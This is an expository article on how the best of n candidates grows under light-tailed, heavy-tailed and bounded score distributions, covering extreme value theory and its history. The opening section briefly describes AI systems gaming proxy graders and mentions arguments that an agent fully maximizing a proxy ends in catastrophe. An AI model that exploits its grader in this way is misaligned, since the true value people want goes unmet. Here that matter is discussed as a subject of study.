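# How fast the best of n candidates grows under light, heavy and bounded tails

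## What the best of n candidates means, and what more candidates always do

Best-of-n selection is a simple form of search in which a searcher draws n candidates independently from the same source, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. For example, a breeder might raise n seedlings and keep the tallest, or a program might sample n answers from a language model and return the one it rates best. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest of n random numbers, describes how high the best score gets. Engineers have long used the same theory to size dams and storm drains.

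Suppose someone wants a one-page summary of a long document. A language model writes 100 drafts, an automatic grader gives each one a number, and a program returns the draft with the highest number. Each draft is a candidate, and the grader's number is its score, X. A draft's true value is how accurate and useful a careful reader would find it. Careful readers are slow and expensive, so the program uses the grader's score as a proxy for their judgement. In a post from the GPT-3 era, OpenAI described training a "reward model" to predict human preferences and using the predictions to pick among sampled answers. In WebGPT, its web-browsing question answerer, picking the best of 64 answers outperformed a version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because making 64 attempts allowed the model to browse many more websites. Even the best of four gave a significant boost in human preferences.

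A proxy score can rise without the true value rising. For example, a grader might reward a confident tone even when the draft is wrong. The gap is easiest to see on problems with checkable answers. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat selection as successful only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. More draws raise both of those top scores. We therefore need to know how much the score rises to judge how much the true value improves, but that alone is not enough.

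The distance matters because of several arguments about strong optimization. *Edge instantiation*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, describes a hypothesis associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky that the maximum of almost any goal people write down lies at a "weird extreme" of the possible solutions. Its example is an AI that is asked to produce smiles and fills space with microscopic smiley faces. A companion entry, *Goodhart's Curse*, adds that picking the top scorer favours candidates whose score overstates their value, and that the effect worsens as the search widens. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which an agent that fully maximizes a proxy for good outcomes provably ends in catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe and the right limit on capability yields valuable results. These arguments mostly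 concern the true maximum, or something close to it. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, for example, considers an agent that generates all plans and takes the one its grader likes best. Real searches consider only finitely many plans, and whether a thousand or a billion candidates come near the region these arguments describe depends on how the best score grows with n.

### The distribution of the highest score

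Let F(x) be the probability that a single candidate scores at most x. The probability that it scores higher is 1 − F(x), and the upper tail of the score is how this probability falls as x rises.

The best of n candidates scores at most x exactly when every one of the n does. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

P(best of n ≤ x) = F(x) × F(x) × … × F(x) = F(x)^n.

If 90% of drafts score 80 or less, the chance that ten drafts all do is 0.9^10, about 35%, so the best of ten beats 80 about 65% of the time. With 100 drafts, the chance that none beats 80 drops to roughly 1 in 38,000. The formula is exact for every n, as Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019) point out in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*. People approximate it only to get a simpler expression for large n.

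Differentiating gives the probability density of the best score, n f(x) F(x)^(n−1), where f is the density of a single score. The factor f(x) is for one candidate scoring x, F(x)^(n−1) is the probability that the other n − 1 score below it, and n counts the candidates that could be the best. Grossmann (2022), in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, integrates this density numerically for 1,000 draws from a normal distribution. The best draw averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and in 95% of cases it is between 2.68 and 4.05 above.

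The derivation assumes that the candidates are independent and all come from the same distribution. Both assumptions hold when a model writes each draft afresh from one fixed prompt, but neither holds when a search keeps revising its best draft. When candidates resemble one another, the best of them generally scores lower than the best of the same number of independent candidates.

### How high in the ranking the winner sits

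The formula F(x)^n depends on F, so its value changes with the scoring rule. Most of that dependence disappears if we measure the winner's percentile instead of its score.

Let U = F(X) be a candidate's percentile, written as the fraction of the source's possible output that scores no higher. If the score is continuous, so that ties have probability zero, U is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the shape of F. For example, a candidate from the top 1% turns up 1% of the time, by definition. Since U is at most u with probability u, the percentile of the best of n candidates is at most u with probability u^n, and its density is n u^(n−1).

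- The average percentile is the integral of u × n u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which is n/(n+1).
- The median percentile solves u^n = 1/2, which gives 0.5^(1/n).
- The winner misses the top fraction p only if all n candidates miss it, so it lands there with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

None of them depends on F, so the same numbers hold for essays, molecules and chess moves, and for a grader of any quality, including a useless one.

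| The winner's position | n = 100 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentile | 99.01 | 99.9999 |
| Median percentile | 99.31 | 99.99993 |
| Chance of the top 1% | 63.4% | practically 100% |
| Chance of the top 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | practically 100% |
| Chance of the top 1 in a million | 0.01% | 63.2% |
| Chance of the top 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.1% |

The figure of 63% recurs because the chance that all n draws miss the top 1/n of their source is (1 − 1/n)^n, which approaches 1/e, about 37%, as n grows. A search of any decent size therefore has roughly a 63% chance of reaching the top 1/n. A 95% chance of reaching the top fraction p takes about 3/p draws, so a 95% chance of a draft from the top 1% takes 299 drafts. When candidates are much rarer than 1 in n, the chance of finding one falls in proportion to their frequency. A million draws have one chance in a thousand of including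 a one-in-a-billion candidate, so candidates that rare are for practical purposes out of reach.

Luck still plays a large part. With 100 drafts, the winner falls between the 97.0th and the 99.95th percentile in 90% of searches. A draft at least that good turns up about once in 34 tries at the low end and once in 1,950 at the high end. The ratio between these two figures, close to 58, stays almost the same for all larger n, so a bigger search shifts the whole range towards the top but doesn't make the winner's rarity any more predictable in relative terms.

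*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) considers best-of-n for language models. The choice depends only on the order in which the grader ranks the candidates, so changing the scores has no effect if the order stays the same. The paper also notes that about half of all selections at n = 64 come from above the 99th percentile (the formula gives 47%). Reward-model benchmarks usually average over the whole range of answers, most of which a search of that size never returns. A grader can therefore have an excellent average and still rank answers badly near the top of the range.

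When scores can tie, as when a grader gives only whole numbers from 1 to 10, the law F(x)^n still holds, but the percentile formulas no longer apply unchanged. If 5% of drafts earn a 10, a batch of 100 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one. Once it does, more drafts can't raise the best score.

### How often the best-so-far improves

As a search runs, the first draft is automatically the best so far, and a later draft becomes the new best only if it beats every earlier one. Statisticians call a draw that does this a record. According to *Record statistics of integrated random walks and the random acceleration process* (2021), Chandler made the first study of records among independent draws, and Rényi independently laid the foundations of a more theoretical approach.

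The count comes from symmetry. Among the first k drafts, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the kth draft is a record with probability 1/k. Adding these probabilities gives the average number of records in n draws, as Sabhapandit (2019) shows in *Extremes and Records*:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577.

The sum is 5.2 for 100 drafts and 14.4 for a million, counting the first draft. The variance is the same sum minus 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², a series that levels off near 1.64. A million draws therefore produce 14.4 records on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. Again, these results don't depend on F, provided the score is continuous.

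New records quickly become rarer. In a million draws, the first thousand bring 7.5 records on average, and the remaining 999,000 bring 6.9. Doubling a search of any size adds about 0.69 records on average, and half the time it adds none, since the best of all 2n candidates is as likely to be in the old half as in the new one. After n draws, the chance that the next k bring no record is n/(n + k), which shrinks so slowly as k grows that the average wait for the next record is infinite.

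A long flat stretch is therefore poor evidence by itself that a search has hit a ceiling, because flat stretches of the same length are just as common when the scores have no ceiling. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the scores themselves, especially the size of the jumps. *Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory* (2011) notes that the expected number of records is the same for every continuous distribution, while the record values generally depend on the distribution. Fourteen improvements might together raise the best score by a negligible amount or by a factor of a thousand.

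### From a percentile to a score

To turn a percentile into a score, define the typical best score q(n) as the score that a single candidate exceeds with probability 1/n:

1 − F(q(n)) = 1/n.

Among n candidates, the expected number that score above q(n) is then exactly one. Sabhapandit gives this as the intuitive reason why the maximum falls near q(n), and Majumdar and colleagues use the same equation to define the typical value of the maximum. By the calculation above, the best score exceeds q(n) about 63% of the time, so q(n) is a little below the median best score. It can also differ from the average best score. For 100 normal scores, q(n) is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, while the exact average of the best, which *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates, is 2.51. Still, q(n) is useful because it takes only one equation to find and, for most familiar distributions,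 grows with n in the same way as the best score.

When a search expands from 100 candidates to a million, q(n) moves from the 99th percentile to the 99.9999th under every continuous distribution. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the typical best rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, a gain of about 0.01. If scores are normal, it rises from 2.33 to 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, so ten thousand times as many candidates roughly double the lead over an average candidate. If the chance of exceeding x falls like 1/x², the typical best rises from 10 to 1,000.

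A source's average score is a poor predictor of which of these growth patterns applies, or even of which of two sources will produce the better top candidate in a larger search. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) compared an image generator with versions of it trained further by reinforcement learning. They drew 128 images for each of 800 difficult prompts and computed the average best score for every batch size up to 128. With a single image, one of the trained versions averaged 0.24 and the original 0.18. With the best of 128, the trained version averaged 0.67 and the original 0.69. For any given number of draws, both models reached the same percentile of their own output. Training had raised the score of a typical image but lowered the scores near the top, which matter more as the batch grows.

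The growth of the best score therefore depends on the number of independent draws and the upper tail of the score distribution. The number of draws determines the best score's approximate percentile, about 1 − 1/n, in the same way for every search. The tail then determines which score is at that percentile. This score varies enormously between searches, although for a very wide range of distributions the rescaled maximum converges to one of only three limit laws. Much of the dispute over whether finite search comes close to the extremes of a proxy is about the tail's effect.

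## The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem and how to tell which case applies

q(n) is the typical best score, but the actual best score varies from one search to the next. For large n, this variation usually follows one of three standard patterns. Three short calculations produce these patterns.

Suppose scores are exponential, so that a candidate exceeds x with probability e^(−x). Then q(n) = ln n, and the probability that the best of n scores at most ln n + x is

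(1 − e^(−x)/n)^n → exp(−e^(−x)).

The limiting distribution doesn't depend on n, so the best score is ln n plus a random amount whose distribution hardly changes as the search grows. In 90% of searches, that amount is between −1.1 and 3.0.

For a power-law score that exceeds x with probability x^(−alpha), q(n) is n^(1/alpha). The probability that the best score is at most x times q(n) is

(1 − x^(−alpha)/n)^n → exp(−x^(−alpha)).

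With heavy tails, the best score varies by a random factor around its typical value, rather than by a random amount added to it. With alpha = 2, that factor is between 0.58 and 4.4 in 90% of searches, however large n is.

Finally, suppose that scores have a maximum and that a candidate lands within e of it with probability e^beta. The probability that the best of n falls short of the maximum by at least y × n^(−1/beta) is

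(1 − y^beta/n)^n → exp(−y^beta).

### The theorem

By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, these are the only limits that can occur. Weisstein, in *Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko Theorem*, gives a compact statement. Let the scores of the n candidates be independent draws from the same distribution F. Suppose there are numbers b(n) and a(n) > 0 such that

P((best of n − b(n))/a(n) ≤ x) = F(a(n)x + b(n))^n → G(x)

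at every x where G is continuous, and suppose G is non-degenerate, meaning that it doesn't put all its probability on a single value. Then G is one of the following, up to a change of location and scale:

- the Gumbel law, G(x) = exp(−e^(−x)) for all x;
- the Fréchet law, G(x) = exp(−x^(−alpha)) for x > 0, and 0 otherwise;
- the Weibull law, G(x) = exp(−(−x)^beta) for x < 0, and 1 otherwise.

Both alpha and beta can be any positive number. The Weibull law here is the mirror image of the Weibull distribution that engineers use for lifetimes, which has a lower bound at zero instead of an upper bound.

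The shift b(n) and the scale a(n) are necessary because F(x)^n shrinks to zero at every fixed x that a candidate has some chance of exceeding. Without rescaling, the best score converges to the top of the range, or grows to infinity if the range is unbounded. The non-degeneracy condition rules out trivial limits, since dividing by a large enough a(n) sends any best score to zero.

A single formula covers all three laws:

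G(x) = exp(−(1 + xi x)^(−1/xi)), wherever 1 + xi x > 0.

Statisticians call this the generalized extreme value distribution, or GEV. A positive shape parameter xi gives the Fréchet law with alpha = 1/xi, and a negative one gives the Weibull law with beta = −1/xi. As xi approaches zero, (1 + xi x)^(−1/xi) approaches e^(−x), which gives the Gumbel law.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages. The central limit theorem guarantees a normal limit for every distribution with finite variance, but the theorem about maxima only restricts what the limit can be if one exists.

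### Who proved it

The theorem took several decades to reach its present form. Maurice Fréchet disliked the dominance of the normal distribution in the theory of measurement errors. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Fréchet, Maurice*, he built an alternative in which the total error is the largest of many elementary errors instead of their sum. He published his limit result in *Sur la loi de probabilité de l'écart maximum* (Fréchet, 1928), which appeared in the 1927 volume of a Polish journal. Fisher and Tippett (1928) independently found all three types in *Limiting Forms of the Frequency Distribution of the Largest or Smallest Member*. Kotz and Nadarajah (2000), in *Extreme Value Distributions*, credit Fréchet with one limit law, while de Haan (1970), in *On Regular Variation and Its Application*, credits him with two.

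In 1936 Richard von Mises gave simple conditions under which a distribution has each of the three limits. Boris Gnedenko announced a rigorous version of the theorem in a short note in 1941 and published the full proof in French in 1943, as Piterbarg and Rodionov (2021) recount in *Certain modern developments in stochastic extreme value theory*. Gnedenko also found exact conditions for belonging to each domain of attraction, the set of score distributions that lead to a given limit law. He was dissatisfied with his condition for the Gumbel domain, both as theory and as a practical test. Improving on it was the main goal of de Haan's work in 1970, which produced one criterion for all three domains.

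### Why there are only three types

A search of mn candidates can be split into m blocks of n, and the best candidate overall is then the best of the m block winners. If the rescaled winner of a block has limit law G(x), then the best of m independent winners, on the same scale, has limit law G(x)^m.

The best of mn candidates is also the winner of one large search. Rescaled with a(mn) and b(mn), it has the limit law G. We now have two limits for the same random quantity on two scales, and by a lemma of Khinchin, non-degenerate limits of this kind can differ only in location and scale. For every m there must therefore be numbers a_m > 0 and b_m such that

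G(x)^m = G(a_m x + b_m).

A law with this property is called max-stable. The best of m draws from it has the same distribution as a single draw, up to a shift and a change of scale. The shift is ln m for the Gumbel law, and the Fréchet law is scaled up by a factor of m^(1/alpha).

To show that no other law qualifies, Smith and Weissman, in the draft textbook *Extreme Values*, follow a simplified proof by de Haan. The equation extends from whole numbers m to every positive multiplier, which we can write as e^s. Let U(t) be the score at which G equals exp(−e^(−t)). This is the score that the best of e^t block winners misses with probability 1/e, so U plays the same role for G as the typical best score does for F. In terms of U, max-stability becomes

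U(t + s) = A(s)U(t) + B(s).

Subtract the same equation with t = 0, and write V(t) = U(t) − U(0) for the gain from enlarging the search by a factor of e^t:

V(t + s) = V(s) + A(s)V(t).

Enlarging the search by e^s and then by e^t gives the same total gain as doing it in the other order. Swapping s and t and comparing the two versions gives

V(t)(1 − A(s)) = V(s)(1 − A(t)).

If A(s) is 1 for every s, gains simply add up: V(t + s) = V(t) + V(s). The only increasing solution is a straight line, V(t) = ct, and this leads to the Gumbel law. If A(s) differs from 1 somewhere, V(t) must be proportional to 1 − A(t). Substituting this into the equation for V gives A(t + s) = A(t)A(s), so A(t) = e^(xi t) for some xi other than zero. With a suitable unit for scores,

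V(t) = (e^(xi t) − 1)/xi.

Setting x = V(t) and solving gives e^(−t) = (1 + xi x)^(−1/xi). Since G is exp(−e^(−t)), this is exactly the GEV formula.

The shape parameter xi therefore describes how the gains in the best score change as the number of candidates is repeatedly multiplied by the same factor. When xi is zero, the gains are equal. When it is positive, each gain is larger than the last by a constant factor, and when it is negative, each is smaller by a constant factor. These are the only possible patterns because the limiting distribution keeps the same form, apart from a shift and rescaling, each time the number of candidates is multiplied.

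### Tests for each domain

The easiest test applies to scores with a smooth density f. Define

phi(x) = (1 − F(x))/f(x).

The function phi(x) = (1 − F(x))/f(x) is the reciprocal of the hazard rate, which measures how quickly the remaining candidates are eliminated as the threshold rises past x. If the slope of phi approaches a number xi as x approaches the top of the range, then F is in the domain of attraction with shape parameter xi, and suitable constants are b(n) = q(n) and a(n) = phi(q(n)). If the slope approaches zero, F is in the Gumbel domain, which is von Mises's hazard condition.

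This is because phi(u) sets the scale of the amount by which scores exceed a high score u. Among candidates that exceed u, the probability of exceeding u + x phi(u) approaches (1 + xi x)^(−1/xi) as u rises. Threshold methods for predicting the best score also rely on this limit. A single candidate exceeds q(n) with probability 1/n, so setting u = q(n) gives a probability of about (1 + xi x)^(−1/xi)/n that it exceeds q(n) + x phi(q(n)). The probability that all n candidates score below that level is then close to the GEV formula.

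In practice the test is a short piece of calculus:

- Exponential scores have phi(x) = 1, with slope 0.
- Normal scores have phi(x) close to 1/x for large x. Its slope is about −1/x², which goes to 0.
- For a lognormal score whose logarithm has standard deviation sigma, phi(x) is about sigma² x/ln x. The slope is about sigma²/ln x, which also goes to 0, though very slowly.
- A power-law score with tail index alpha has phi(x) = x/alpha, so xi = 1/alpha.
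- Scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1 have phi(x) = 1 − x, so xi = −1.

The von Mises conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a limit to exist. Gnedenko's conditions for the Fréchet and Weibull domains are both necessary and sufficient.

A score is in the Fréchet domain if and only if it has no maximum and, for every t > 0,

(1 − F(tx))/(1 − F(x)) → t^(−alpha) as x → ∞.

Mathematicians call this regular variation. It means that doubling a high score divides the chance of exceeding it by about 2^alpha, no matter how high the score already is. The tail may include factors that change more slowly than any power of x, such as ln x. A normal tail does not vary regularly, because the divisor grows with the score. Going from 2 to 4 standard deviations divides the chance by about 700, and going from 4 to 8 divides it by about 50 billion.

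The condition for the Weibull domain is the same idea applied to the remaining distance from the ceiling. There must be a finite maximum M, and for every t > 0,

(1 − F(M − te))/(1 − F(M − e)) → t^beta as e → 0.

Halving the distance to the maximum must divide the chance of landing that close by about 2^beta. It isn't enough that a maximum exists.

Gnedenko's condition for the Gumbel domain measures how far scores exceed a threshold t in units given by some positive function of t, but he left open how to find that function. De Haan showed that the mean excess m(t), the average amount by which candidates scoring above t exceed t, always works. A score is in the Gumbel domain if and only if, among those candidates, the probability of exceeding t + x m(t) approaches e^(−x) for every x ≥ 0 as t approaches the top of the range. Excesses over a high threshold are then approximately exponential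 when measured in units of m(t).

De Haan's single criterion can use the typical best score, q(n), directly. If a limit law exists, the gain in q(n) from each tenfold increase in n is eventually about 10^xi times the previous gain, which is easy to check numerically. For uniform scores, going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.09 and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.009, so the factor is 1/10 and xi is −1. For a tail of 1/x², the factor is the square root of 10.

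| Gain in q(n) | Normal | Exponential | Lognormal (sigma = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 candidates | 0.76 | 2.30 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.63 | 2.30 | 19.2 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.55 | 2.30 | 29.9 |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 44.8 |

All three distributions are in the Gumbel domain, so the ratio between successive gains must approach 1. For exponential scores it equals 1 from the start. By a million candidates, it has risen only from 0.82 to 0.89 for normal scores and fallen only from 1.64 to 1.50 for lognormal scores. Someone who had only the lognormal column could easily mistake it for a power law with a tail index near 6.

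As a partial remedy, Smith and Weissman recommend replacing xi with the slope of phi at q(n), which they call the penultimate approximation. For normal scores this local shape parameter is −0.13 at n = 100 and −0.04 at a million; for lognormal scores it is 0.25 and 0.16. At realistic n, the local value is often more useful than xi. Fisher and Tippett noticed in 1928 that a Weibull law fits the best of n normal scores better than the limiting Gumbel law does. For normal scores the error of the Gumbel approximation shrinks like 1/ln n, and that of the penultimate approximation like 1/(ln n)².

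### Where familiar distributions fall

Smith and Weissman classify most of the distributions below, and Kotz and Nadarajah add the logistic. The geometric and Poisson entries follow *The maximum domain of attraction of multivariate extreme value distributions is small* (Leonetti and Khorrami Chokami, 2022). The second column gives the approximate chance of exceeding a high score x, omitting constant factors.

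| Score distribution | Upper tail | Limit law | xi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−x) | Gumbel | 0 |
| Logistic | e^(−x) | Gumbel | 0 |
| Gamma | e^(−x) times a power of x | Gumbel | 0 |
| Normal | e^(−x²/2)/x | Gumbel | 0 |
| Lifetime Weibull, exponent p | e^(−x^p) | Gumbel | 0 |
| Lognormal | normal tail in ln x | Gumbel | 0 |
| Minus a lognormal | ceiling at 0, approached very slowly | Gumbel | 0 |
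| Pareto | x^(−alpha) | Fréchet | 1/alpha |
| Cauchy | 1/x | Fréchet | 1 |
| Student's t, k degrees of freedom | x^(−k) | Fréchet | 1/k |
| F, with d degrees of freedom in the denominator | x^(−d/2) | Fréchet | 2/d |
| Uniform | distance to the maximum | Weibull | −1 |
| Beta(a, b) | (distance to the maximum)^b | Weibull | −1/b |
| Geometric | falls by a constant factor at each whole number | none | – |
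| Poisson | falls faster and faster at each whole number | none | – |
| 1 − F(x) = 1/ln x | 1/ln x | none | – |

The Weibull distribution used for lifetimes is in the Gumbel domain, despite its name. The shortest of n lifetimes leads to a Weibull law, as does the strength of the weakest link in a chain.

This classification depends only on the upper tail. Changing a distribution below any fixed score that candidates can exceed leaves its limit law unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive constant. A nonlinear change of scale can change the limit law. For example, if a grader's confidence in each draft is expressed as log-odds that follow a standard logistic distribution, the scores are in the Gumbel domain. Converting the log-odds to probabilities makes them uniform between 0 and 1, which puts them in the Weibull domain. Exponentiating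 the log-odds gives plain odds, whose tail is a power law with alpha = 1, in the Fréchet domain. The same draft has the highest score on all three scales. The class therefore depends on the scale as well as the candidates, and it means little until someone has decided which scale matters.

### One limit law, many growth rates

The limit law describes how the best score fluctuates around b(n), in units of a(n). The growth rate is that of b(n), which has to be worked out from the tail. Knowing which of the three laws applies is therefore not enough to determine how fast the best score grows.

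Growth rates vary widely within the Gumbel domain. With a million candidates, the typical best score is 4.75 for standard normal scores, 13.8 for exponential scores and 116 for lognormal scores with sigma = 1. The fluctuations have the same shape in all three cases, but as n rises from 100 to a million, their unit a(n) shrinks from 0.38 to 0.20 for normal scores, stays at 1 for exponential scores and grows from 3.8 to 23 for lognormal scores. Piterbarg and Rodionov call the domain extremely broad and describe proposals to divide it further by the number of nested logarithms in a distribution's unit of overshoot.

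The popular labels for the three limit laws do little harm as names, but they are a poor guide to which scores belong to which law. *Extreme-Value Theory* (2013), a set of lecture notes, calls the Fréchet law heavy-tailed, the Gumbel law light-tailed and the Weibull law bounded. Yet the lognormal has a heavy tail, since it falls more slowly than every exponential, and its limit is Gumbel. Kotz and Nadarajah also wrongly place every non-degenerate distribution with an upper bound in the Weibull domain.

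The best of n scores can have a Gumbel limit even when the scores have a ceiling. Suppose we search for fast programs, scoring each by minus its running time, and running times are lognormal. No score can exceed zero, but Smith and Weissman show that the lowest of n lognormal draws has a limit of Gumbel type, so the highest score does too. With sigma = 1 and a median running time of one second, the typical best time falls from 0.098 seconds with 100 programs to 0.0086 seconds with a million. The best score is only 11 times closer to the ceiling with 10,000 times as many programs, whereas it would be 10,000 times closer if the scores were uniform.

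The class partly determines how fast q(n) grows. In the Fréchet domain, q(n) grows like n^(1/alpha), apart from factors that change more slowly than any power of n. In the Weibull domain, the distance to the maximum shrinks like n^(−1/beta), again apart from such factors. A nonzero xi therefore determines the main exponent. If xi is zero, power-law growth is ruled out, but a huge range of slower rates remains possible, whether or not the distribution has a maximum.

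The class also affects how predictable the best score is in relative terms. For scores in the Gumbel domain without a maximum, de Haan proved that the unit of overshoot, a(n), becomes negligible compared with the score, so the best of n is eventually close to q(n) in percentage terms. This happens slowly for lognormal scores, where a(n) is still 20% of q(n) at a million candidates. In the Fréchet domain the relative spread persists however large n becomes. Two equally large searches of a source with alpha = 2 will often return best scores that differ by a factor of two or more.

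### Scores with no limit law

The theorem applies only if a limit exists, and several ordinary scores have none. This condition is easy to leave out of a summary. The abstract of *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (2020), an introductory review, describes the largest value as having only three possible shapes and doesn't mention that a limit might not exist.

The number of heads a fair coin shows before its first tail has a geometric distribution. It reaches k with probability 2^(−k), so the best of n such scores should be near log2 n. With 1,024 candidates, the chance that the best falls short of log2 n is 37%. With 1,448 it is 49%, and with 2,048 it is back to 37%. This cycle repeats each time n doubles. No choice of a(n) and b(n) removes the cycle, because the best score varies by only a few units, and the steps between whole numbers remain significant relative to that variation however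 large n gets.

Poisson scores are even more concentrated. Their tail falls so steeply that, for large n, the best of n is almost always one of two neighbouring whole numbers. If a grader gives only whole marks from 1 to 10, the best score is almost always 10 when n is large, so no rescaling gives a non-degenerate limit distribution.

The best of n geometric scores still follows a growth law. A geometric score is an exponential score rounded down to a whole number, so the best of n is within one unit of the best of the corresponding exponential scores. That is accurate enough for someone who only needs to know how high the search reaches.

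The theorem can also fail because the tail is too heavy. If a candidate exceeds x with probability 1/ln x, the typical best score is e^n. With 100 candidates, the best score lies between e^34 and e^1,950 in 90% of searches, a range far too wide for any shift and scale to capture. In the hazard test, the slope of phi goes to infinity. Taking logarithms makes the theorem apply, because the logarithm of the score exceeds y with probability 1/y, which puts it in the Fréchet domain with alpha = 1.

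A smooth tail of moderate weight can fail as well. Smith and Weissman give the example

1 − F(x) = (1 + delta sin(ln x))/x,

with delta small. The tail stays close to 1/x, but it wobbles around it forever, and each wobble covers the same range of ln x. Doubling a high score therefore never settles down to dividing the chance by a fixed number. Sidney Resnick proved a curious result about this case. Draw one score from this distribution and one from its twin, with the sign of delta reversed, and keep the higher. The wobbles cancel to leading order, and the resulting score does have a limit law.

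Smith and Weissman write that nearly all continuous distributions found in practice have a limit, and that continuous counterexamples are hard to construct. This is compatible with Leonetti and Khorrami Chokami's proof that the distributions with a limit form a topologically small set, because the proof covers every probability distribution, including a vast number that nobody would ever write down. "Small" also has a technical sense here, in which the rational numbers are a small part of the number line. Like the rationals, the distributions with a limit are dense, so there is one arbitrarily close to any distribution.

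In their proof of density, they take any distribution, cut off a tiny fraction at the top and attach a normal tail in its place. The new distribution is almost identical to the old one over most of its range, but it is in the Gumbel domain. Attaching a power-law tail instead would put it in the Fréchet domain. If the replaced fraction is one in a million, a sample of a thousand scores will almost certainly contain nothing from it. Even a perfect fit to those scores would therefore not determine the limit law, unless there is some further reason to believe that the tail continues in the same way.

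## Normal, exponential and lognormal scores

We find the growth rates for normal, exponential and lognormal scores by solving 1 − F(q(n)) = 1/n for the typical best score q(n). The solution takes one line for exponential scores but longer for normal scores, because the normal tail has no simple formula. Normal scores are the most common in practice, because a score that adds up many small independent contributions tends to be roughly normal. We measure normal scores in standard deviations above the mean.

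### Deriving the normal law

The normal density is f(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), and the tail 1 − F(x) is the integral of f(t) over all t above x. Multiplying f(t) by t/x can only increase the integral, because t is larger than x throughout the range. The integral of t f(t) from x upwards is exactly f(x), so

1 − F(x) < f(x)/x.

The upper bound f(x)/x is also a good approximation to the true tail. *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (Gasull, Jolis and Utzet, 2013) uses a matching lower bound, x f(x)/(x² + 1), which is 16% below the upper bound at 2.33 standard deviations and 4% below it at 4.75. The ratio of f(x)/x to the true tail tends to 1, so both can use the same shift b(n) and scale a(n). *Maxima of Weibull-like distributions and the Lambert W function* (2013) also relies on this general property.

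Now set f(x)/x equal to 1/n and take logarithms:

x²/2 + ln x + ½ ln(2π) = ln n.

When x is large, x²/2 is much bigger than the other two terms on the left. Dropping them gives the first approximation, x ≈ √(2 ln n). To improve on it, substitute √(2 ln n) for x inside the small term ln x and solve again:

x² ≈ 2 ln n − ln ln n − ln 4π.

Finally, √(A² − c) is close to A − c/(2A) when c is small compared with A², so

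q(n) ≈ √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln n)).

With 100 candidates this gives 3.03 − 0.67 = 2.37, against an exact value of 2.33. Gasull and colleagues prove that q(n)² lies between 2 ln n − ln(4π ln n) and 2 ln n for every n ≥ 2, so √(2 ln n) is always too high. The constant ln 4π, which Majumdar and colleagues cover with an ellipsis, is larger than ln ln n until n reaches about 287,000.

On average, the best score is a little higher than q(n). *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives expansions in which the average is above q(n) by about 0.577/√(2 ln n) and the median by about 0.367/√(2 ln n).

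| n | √(2 ln n) | With the correction | Exact q(n) | Exact average of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.37 | 2.33 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.12 | 3.09 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.85 |
| 1 million | 5.26 | 4.77 | 4.75 | 4.86 |
| 1 billion | 6.44 | 6.01 | 6.00 | 6.09 |
| 10 billion | 6.79 | 6.37 | 6.36 | 6.45 |

√(2 ln n) overestimates the average best score by 21% at 100 candidates, 8% at a million and 6% at a billion. It underestimates the number of candidates needed to reach a given average by a much larger factor. An average of 3.03 takes about 500 candidates, not 100, and an average of 5.26 takes about 7.6 million, not one million. This factor grows roughly like √(ln n), even though the percentage error in the score shrinks.

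DasGupta and colleagues urge people not to use √(2 ln n) to estimate the average best score unless n is "fantastically large". Their example is a common rule for separating real signals from noise, which accepts a measurement only if it exceeds √(2 ln n), roughly the level that the highest of n pure-noise measurements is supposed to reach. In simulations with n = 10,000 and 60 weak signals, the rule detected 6.17 signals on average. Thresholds based on better estimates of the highest noise value detected up to 13.64, but produced more false alarms.

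The square-root law is correct in the limit. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) proves that the scores of the winner, the runner-up and any other fixed place in the ranking, each divided by √(2 ln n), tend to 1 as n grows. In the proof, the expected number of candidates who score more than 10% above √(2 ln n) is at most n^(−0.21), which goes to zero, while the expected number who score above 90% of √(2 ln n) grows without limit. At a million candidates, though, that second number is still only 1.1.

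### The cost of one more standard deviation

To raise the best score a search typically reaches from s to s + 1 standard deviations, we have to multiply the number of candidates by the ratio of the two tail probabilities. The densities at s and s + 1 differ by a factor of e^(s + 1/2), and the division by x in the tail approximation contributes another factor of (s + 1)/s, close to 1 when s is large. For each further standard deviation, the number of candidates therefore has to grow by a factor about e times the previous one.

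| Typical best score | Candidates needed | Factor over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | |
| 3 | 741 | 17 |
| 4 | 31,600 | 43 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 110 |
| 6 | 1.0 billion | 291 |
| 7 | 780 billion | 771 |

At one draft per second, reaching a typical best score of 5 takes 40 days, 6 takes 32 years and 7 takes nearly 25,000 years. Generating drafts a thousand times faster would raise the typical best score of a search that already reaches 6 by only slightly more than one standard deviation.

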